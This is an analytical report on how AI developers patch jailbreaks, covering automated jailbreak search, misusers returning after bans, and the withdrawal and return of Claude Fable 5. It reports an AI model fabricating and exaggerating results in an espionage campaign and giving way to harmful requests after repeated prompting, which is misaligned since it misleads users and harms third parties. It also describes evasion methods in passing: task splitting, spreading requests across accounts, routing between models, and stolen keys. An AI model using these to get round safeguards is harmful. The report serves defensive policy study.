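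A more troubling complaint is that a fix may not have worked. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, reports that a security researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT, a centre that handles reports of software flaws, found seven ways to jailbreak large language models. Two worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them as resolved, and he described the jailbreaks publicly in July. A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, he tried one of them, called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says the company does not answer his reports.

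Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, so the jailbreak had worked for more than three months after his public description. People may have known about it for much longer. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a warning published on April 25, 2025, also describes a jailbreak called Inception. If it is the same one, almost 19 months had passed since that warning.

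This is one man's account of his own test, and chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on different days. But if he is right, the failure was basic, because even an instance fix should stop an unchanged prompt, and a regression test should reveal when it doesn't. Under the formula, a jailbreak marked as resolved that still works is worse than one awaiting repair, because the developer has stopped looking at it.

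Outside testers who try to verify a fix cannot always do so. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI could not confirm how well the final safeguards held up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI may well have fixed the jailbreak, but outsiders had no independent measurement of when *F* ended.

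*F* has no end for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI points out that users can also switch off separate classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Quickly fixing a model on the developer's own servers may therefore matter less once a downloadable model can do the same things. AISI still thinks strong safeguards on the most capable systems are worthwhile, because they delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

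### Does AI-run search help attackers or developers more?

Misusers and developers can now both use AI to do much of the searching for jailbreaks. Automated search by misusers shortens *S*, while automated search by developers mostly lengthens it by finding jailbreaks before anyone uses them. Automation may also shorten *F* by speeding up detection and repair.

Attackers gained a new method in February 2026, when Davies and colleagues published an automated search that needs no inside access to the model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that it had "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery" and then discussed AISI's six-hour result on GPT-5.5. That result is weak evidence for the claim. In 2025, Davies had reported about ten minutes for harmful categories outside biology, so six hours for cyberattacks could just as well mean that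 OpenAI's defences had improved. Stronger evidence is that the method defeated Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of human effort.

Developers can put far more resources into searching for jailbreaks than most misusers can. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it said the automated search would continue after release. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, so the automated search evidently missed jailbreaks that a few skilled people could find. Human attackers also outperformed automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

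OpenAI has linked finding and fixing more fully for prompt injection. In December 2025, it described how it protects the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages and act for the user. The company trained an AI attacker to find injections that work on the agent. In one demonstration, the agent sent a resignation letter in the user's name when the user only wanted an out-of-office reply. When the attacker found a new class of injection, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update.

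The AI attacker could see the agent's full reasoning during its tests, which people outside the company cannot see. This gives the developer a lasting advantage in finding injections, and outside attackers have no time to exploit those it finds and fixes first. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection will probably never be completely solved.

The measured improvement is large, at least against known attacks. On OpenAI's test of injections through search results and calls to other software, the score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. But without its other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors, even though OpenAI had searched for weaknesses more intensively than for any earlier release. Greater general ability doesn't seem to help either. AISI found almost no relation between how capable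 models are and how well they resist attacks (R² = 0.097, meaning differences in capability account for about a tenth of the differences in robustness). More capable models may also be better at attacking other models.

Automation can speed up repairs as well. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* quotes Dennis Klinkhammer, a machine learning researcher in Cologne, who considers artificial training data the key to keeping up because developers can produce it quickly. But developers also have to decide how many legitimate requests the new version may block, test it against old attacks, and deploy it. If AI cuts the search for a jailbreak from 40 days to four but the fix only from one day to half a day, the share of time when a jailbreak is open rises from 2.4% to 11%.

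The evidence so far suggests that AI-run search has helped expert attackers more than it has sped up repairs, but the number of attempts the search needs may limit how much misusers benefit. Davies and colleagues reported that their search set off the classifiers many times before it succeeded, and they recommended that developers look for such patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. AISI's testers can keep going after a thousand blocked requests, but a misuser can do so only if the developer leaves his accounts open that long or if he can replace them faster than the developer bans them.

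## What do actual misusers do when they are caught?

Some misusers replace their accounts faster than developers ban them. The evidence comes from threat reports that AI companies publish about people they have caught. Most jailbreak studies rely on researchers and paid testers, but these reports cover spies, fraudsters and propagandists, as well as some scientists whose intentions are unclear. In several cases, they also describe what the misusers did after they were caught.

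### An espionage campaign in September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

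The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and each task they gave Claude looked like ordinary technical work. In mid-September 2025, the length and intensity of their activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

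Anthropic did not say whether the group came back or when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the misuse lasted. Even ten days is long for this kind of misuse. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a network, and two to six hours to extract a database. A ban could prevent further intrusions without undoing earlier ones. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who could have continued without Claude.

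Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

### Coming back after a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, Anthropic had seen methods like GTG-1002's among every type of attacker it investigated, partly because free software now does much of the coordination. The table shows how six other cases were discovered and what Anthropic learned about the misusers' next steps.

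| Case | How Anthropic noticed | Known duration or scale | What the misusers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller giving scientists covert access to Claude | A classifier blocked a grant application | Dozens of scientists | Returned within days |
| Mass copying of Claude's abilities, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba | Not published | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 | Moved to a second pool of accounts |
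| Lone hacker attacking European political organisations | Not published | One month on stolen access | Not published |
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | A tip from OpenAI about repeat misuse on its own service | Several sessions | Not published |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | At least 1,500 headlines, 29 accounts | Anthropic expects an attempt to return |
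| Guidance software for missiles in Yemen | Internal investigation | Three weapons programmes | Already had simulation tools that work without Claude |

The reseller's response is the best documented. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about risky experiments on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid where the requests came from. The reseller regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

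The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other models with looser safeguards. Before releasing a new version, the platform's developer ran a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but the operator was using a regression test, as developers do after a patch, to check that Anthropic's safeguards no longer blocked its customers' requests.

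Other misusers adapted within a conversation. An operator linked to Chinese security services asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that built tools for spying on people in Iran, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work into smaller pieces.

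Misusers who adapt can still end up worse off. A researcher planning dangerous work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. These models gave mainly clerical help, and Anthropic judged that they provided little uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system. Another group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese AI company Zhipu, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. It eventually gave up and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect that model, but some of the misuse moves to other models.

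### Opportunists and persistent groups

Many misusers may copy a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it stops working. A patch stops them much as a repair fixes a random fault, because they do not look for a replacement. In the prompts that Piet and colleagues collected in 2023, users kept returning to a small number of popular jailbreaks. Threat reports contain little about people who give up, because companies choose notable cases and a person who leaves after one failed attempt gives investigators little to describe.

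Patching can therefore stop most misusers and still leave much of the harm. If 990 opportunists would each do one unit of harm in a year and ten persistent misusers would each do 100, a patch that stops every opportunist would stop 99% of the misusers but prevent only about half of the harm. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published real ones, and counts of banned accounts don't measure how much harm patching prevents.

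Many of the reported cases involve crimes that existed before chatbots, such as the romance scams and fake legal services in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It found that misusers mostly used AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new abilities to attack. Someone who loses access to ChatGPT can often continue the same scam more slowly or with another company's model.

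Persistence does not require much money. One person in Bangladesh ran the fake-news operation through all 29 accounts. The lone hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Funding therefore seems a poor way to tell which misusers will adapt. Whether a person tries again after a refusal or a ban matters more, and AI makes trying again easier.

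Well-funded groups can search on a larger scale. Anthropic found that one AI developer had sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software and to rewrite the software until it went undetected. The group was adapting to a patch in the same way, with little human effort, although the security products were not AI safeguards.

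### What the companies cannot see or do not publish

Threat reports include only misuse that somebody noticed. Outside tips exposed two of the nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report, which is one sign of how much companies miss. One tip came from OpenAI and the other from investigators who track the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The second exposed a Russian operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic and had the widest reach of the eight campaigns that Anthropic rated. Anthropic might have found both campaigns later through its own monitoring.

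The misusers who appear in these reports may also be unusually careless. Three Iranian influence operations hid their locations but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. The users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked an account to a known hacking group partly because its registration email address had reportedly been used for phishing. Misusers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to be caught, and their methods may be better.

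Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is or what share of misusers return. It also has a commercial interest in some of its accounts, which accuse competitors of copying its models. It has reasons to publicise successful investigations, and it may withhold details that would help misusers or embarrass customers. It did admit to several failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

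A company usually loses sight of a misuser once it bans him. If he returns with a new account that nobody connects to the old one, or moves to another service, he seems to have stopped. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that misusers may use several AI models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only part of it.

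### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

Unlike a patch, which blocks a request, a ban removes the person who made it, at least until he gets another account. This slows the search for a jailbreak. In the earlier example of a service with 99 rare weaknesses, a misuser needed about 1,000 attempts to find one. If the developer bans each account after ten blocked attempts, he needs about 100 accounts. If opening each one takes him half an hour, the bans add about 50 hours to his search.

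Someone who buys accounts in bulk loses far less time. One of the two pools that Anthropic linked to Alibaba contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, enough for nearly 50,000 attempts at ten per account. Anthropic therefore tries to trace linked accounts to a single organisation and ban them together. Resellers make this harder because they can serve many unrelated customers. One reseller had more than a dozen, and one of those customers got a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour.

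Bans work worst against stolen access. Companies that build products on Claude identify themselves with digital keys. Criminals steal these keys from the companies' systems, so the misuse appears to come from a legitimate customer. The hacker who attacked European political organisations used stolen keys for a month, switching between them. Cancelling a key stops its misuse, but it also interrupts the customer's business, and the thief can switch to another key.

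Identity checks make it harder still for a banned user to return, because a new identity is harder to get than a new email address. They also help a developer connect several accounts to one person. Anthropic requires some users to prove who they are when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. But criminals can borrow or steal identities. One group in Anthropic's report had automated its way past identity checks at online marketplaces and financial exchanges, and had taken over sessions in which real people had completed the checks. Someone using a stolen key avoids the checks, because the key's owner has already passed any that were required. Identity checks also reduce legitimate users' privacy and may exclude people without accepted documents.

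A developer can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted, as OpenAI does through its access programme for GPT-6 Astra's cyber features. Rewording a request is then no longer the easiest route for a misuser outside the programme, who has to defeat the stricter public safeguards, pass the vetting, or steal access from someone who has. The developer can keep the public safeguards strict because fewer legitimate specialists rely on the public version.

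Anthropic found groups of misusers trying to get access to restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and vetted-access programmes. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, and all failed. The group did steal ordinary keys from an AI supplier, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, the most restricted ones it offers. This fits the idea that stricter access works, but fewer people can use the Mythos models, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

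Vetting is least reliable when applicants are who they claim to be. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been used to cause harm. In two other cases, researchers in state-backed programmes worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and the classifiers let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to trusted users. But scientists may not know what their employer intends. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

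### Harm spread thinly

Account-based measures work only if the developer notices a problem with an account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested what happens when somebody splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent. They had AI models write difficult questions about biology and cybersecurity, and kept only those that well-guarded models refused, weaker models got wrong, and strong models without those safeguards could answer. Only about 1% of the biology questions passed.

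On the 50 biology questions that remained, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the task raised it to 50.6%. The test is small, and some correct answers were lucky guesses because the questions are multiple-choice. The researchers also treated agreement between strong models as proof that an answer was right. But the difference between the methods is large, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests could still provide much of the information needed for a harmful task.

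Splitting also made the misuse harder to detect. The researchers measured how often a detector rated a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 71% on ordinary jailbreaks and 60% on split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 89% and 76%, respectively.

Looking at a person's requests together helped identify misusers. Brown and colleagues gave a larger model up to 30 of each user's most suspicious past requests and asked it to judge the user. Its score rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for users. Misusers who also made many harmless requests were still harder to identify without more false positives. The method also assumes that the developer can connect every request to the right person, which fails when one person uses many accounts.

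Suppose harmless users make an average of one suspicious request a month by chance, and a developer reviews any account that makes five in a month. About 0.4% of harmless users would be reviewed each month. A misuser who needed to make 100 suspicious requests in a month could avoid review by spreading them across 25 accounts. If the developer lowered the limit to three, the misuser would need 50 accounts, but about 8% of harmless users would be reviewed, roughly 22 times as many as before.

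Real misusers have spread their work in a similar way. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, a Russian-speaking group developing malicious software used temporary email addresses for single ChatGPT sessions and improved the program a little in each one. OpenAI eventually banned the accounts. Reviewers are more likely to catch this kind of misuse if they can see what several accounts have in common, such as their subject or pattern of use, than if they judge each account alone.

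### Models that nobody can recall

A misuser can also avoid bans by running an open-weight model on his own computers, where no developer can watch him or withdraw the model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform kept running on locally installed models, so the people it monitored gained little from the ban.

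Some misusers use both kinds of model at once. A Chinese military researcher who built software for targeting air defences, including sites in Taiwan, used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. Brown and colleagues studied the general case, in which a misuser gives the openly harmful parts of a task to a weaker model that does not refuse, and the harmless-looking parts to a stronger one that would refuse the whole task. The stronger model's developer may therefore see only the harmless-looking parts.

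A misuser who moves entirely to a weaker model loses some ability. Brown and colleagues define the uplift from a guarded model as a misuser's success rate with its help minus his success rate with the weaker model alone. If those rates are 50% and 20%, the guarded model adds 30 percentage points, and blocking him completely removes them. Once he can reach 45% with downloadable models alone, the same block removes only five points.

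Illicit copying may help downloadable models catch up. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people carry out cyberattacks or do dangerous work in biology, even when few of the copied answers concern those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to the copy. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude also release models for anyone to download. If Anthropic's findings are right, some of the accounts it fails to ban in time could help produce models that no one can withdraw.

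## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about patching?

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the decision, so the case is poor evidence of how misusers behave. It is better evidence of what a developer can do when somebody gets past the safeguards of its most capable model, and of how hard it is to agree on whether a jailbreak matters.

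### From release to return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers, including the US government and AISI, had also attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

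On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called Trump administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

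At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which are legal limits on who may receive a technology. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

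On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after nearly 19 days without it. Anthropic had expected to need one to ten days to adjust its classifiers for weapons of mass destruction. The 19 days were longer, but they do not measure how quickly Anthropic made the repair, because it was also negotiating with the government.

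### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request, described their work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

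Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, considered this routine defensive work, not a bypass. Defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so she argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse for them. She had told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other people's code, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*. Moussouris accepted that the model's output might help attackers but thought its value to defenders outweighed the risk.

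Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave attackers roughly no uplift. The company found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could produce the same demonstration.

The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and get past their protections against malicious use, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic overconfident and said the government would not have stepped in if the company,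 instead of dismissing the weakness as isolated, had fixed it or paused access.

A reasonable argument supports this position. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so a complete failure of Fable's safeguards would give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Despite thousands of hours of testing, Amazon's researchers reported a gap two days after the release, and finding one gap is some reason to expect others.

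But their report was weak evidence that such a failure was close. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug. Amazon had not claimed otherwise, Axios reported in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

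Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. They wanted the government to base restrictions on scientific evidence and enforce them openly.

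Moussouris says her colleagues signed without reading Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of what experts thought about the restrictions but not an independent check of the jailbreak. The letter also had critics. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

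Based on the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this particular technique. Most of that evidence comes from the company itself and a reviewer it chose, but outsiders with access to the report and to weaker models could test the claim that those models could do the same.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. In a later account of its safeguards, Anthropic described how it intended Fable 5 to handle each. "Dual use" means work that can help either attackers or defenders.

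| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system during an authorised test, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
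| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 70 or more. A developer who blocks only scores of 70 or more has no margin. If a misuser finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points, a harmful request that would have scored 75 scores 55 and gets through. If the developer blocks scores of 40 or more, the same disguise fails on harmful requests. It can still get a borderline request through by lowering its score from 50 to 30, but the misuser gains much less from the answer. The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

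Anthropic considered Amazon's technique a borderline case. It calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin, and narrow harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. It judged all the Fable jailbreaks reported by June 30 to be minor.

Anthropic patched the technique anyway, and says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, it says, the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes further than Anthropic did and credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure.

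The figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about. It does not indicate how well the classifier would do against someone who knew about the patch and looked for another way in. Defences with similar figures have often failed against such attackers.

The patch also made the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside measurement from the company's own benchmarks:

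| Test | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after its return |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software engineering: tracing faults from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The returned model solved 54.8% of the software tasks at the first attempt, about 10 points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable had lost about half of its lead over that model. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults, perhaps because a classifier can mistake looking for the cause of a fault for looking for a security flaw. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, but its comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes made before the model returned.

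When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a false positive results in a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Moussouris still objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence and that the organisations most in need of help would rarely qualify for Mythos.

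A developer can narrow its safety margin again once its classifier improves. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 because it had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but did not report how many the classifier missed.

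Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it is the cautious approach. A margin that starts too wide annoys legitimate users, and the developer can use their complaints to correct it, whereas misusers who get through a margin that starts too narrow don't complain.

### Claims of further bypasses

People claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the patch. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) dismissed the restriction on cyberattacks as already broken. Resilient Cyber also mentions a claim by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator. These claims are compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30, since a person can get past the safeguards and still gain access to little of what they block.

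Two days after the model returned, a security researcher said on X that he had jailbroken it again. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported this as an online rumour. The claim is not enough to show that the patch failed, and a jailbreak using a different method would not contradict the 99% figure. Someone with a universal jailbreak might also keep it secret, as some people do with jailbreaks for other models.

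Anthropic took steps to hear of such discoveries sooner. It opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It had already required customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days. This helps its staff investigate jailbreaks afterwards, but Anthropic admits that it has real drawbacks for its relations with customers.

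### No earlier version to restore

OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update by restoring the previous GPT-4o, which did nearly the same job. Anthropic could not do this with Fable 5, which was three days old and had no earlier version. Anthropic kept the older Claude models in service, but they were less capable, so reverting to them meant giving up the abilities that people had wanted Fable for.

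Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 is a rollback applied to one request at a time. It also changes what counts as a safe state. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable in Amazon's test and write the same demonstration, so the patch did not make that output unavailable. It ensured that anyone who got it would get it from a model that Anthropic considered less dangerous in general. This makes sense if the aim is to restrict access to abilities that only Fable and Mythos have, but it does little for someone worried about the output in the report.

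Withdrawing the whole service is harder to justify. Suppose an open weakness does *h* units of extra harm a day, the service provides *b* units of benefit a day, and a repair takes *F* days. Leaving the service running during the repair does *F* × *h* units of extra harm, and withdrawing it loses *F* × *b* units of benefit. Withdrawal is therefore better only if *h* is greater than *b*, however long the repair takes.

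If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, *h* was close to zero and the withdrawal was a mistake. But nobody knew *h* for certain on June 12. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the service was worth 5 units a day and officials saw a 1% chance that the jailbreak would lead to 1,000 units of harm a day. The expected harm was then 10 units a day, so a pause was reasonable. If a few days of testing cut that chance to 0.1%, the expected harm fell to 1 unit a day and the service should have returned. A brief precautionary pause can therefore be sensible even when the same evidence would not support a long one.

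The formula leaves out effects on everybody else. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to some. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security experts feared developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. Techzine linked OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 to the Fable episode. Developers may also become less willing to let outsiders test their models if a report of a minor weakness can end in a shutdown.

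### A scale for severity

Both sides were arguing about how bad a jailbreak has to be before a developer patches it or takes the model offline, and no agreed standard existed. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

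| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

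Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough on its own or if no repair is possible in the near term. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. If somebody got a model to do the same thing today, the gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would then be rated CJS-0, whatever its other three scores were.

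Amazon's technique would probably get the same result. It was easy to use, and anyone might have come up with it, but Anthropic found that weaker models could match its output, so its capability gain would be zero or close to it. Government reviewers might have disagreed, arguing that the report revealed a gap that might lead to more dangerous output. They might even have treated Moussouris's view that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour as a reason to raise the level, although she meant it as a reason to leave the behaviour alone.

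Scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can do with existing tools is sensible, because it directs repairs to the weaknesses that help attackers most. But a jailbreak's score falls as other models catch up, even though attackers are no less able to do harm. Testing what other models can do also takes time, and the government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes in June.

The scale was modelled on CVSS, which security teams have used for nearly two decades to score software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea but warns against copying the way people used CVSS. Many organisations decided what to repair first by severity score, without considering whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or what the affected system could reach. The same jailbreak is much worse in a model with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, and Anthropic's four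 axes do not capture that difference. Resilient Cyber's author would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, since developers would otherwise be grading failures in their own products. He helped found a rival scoring project and acknowledges the bias.

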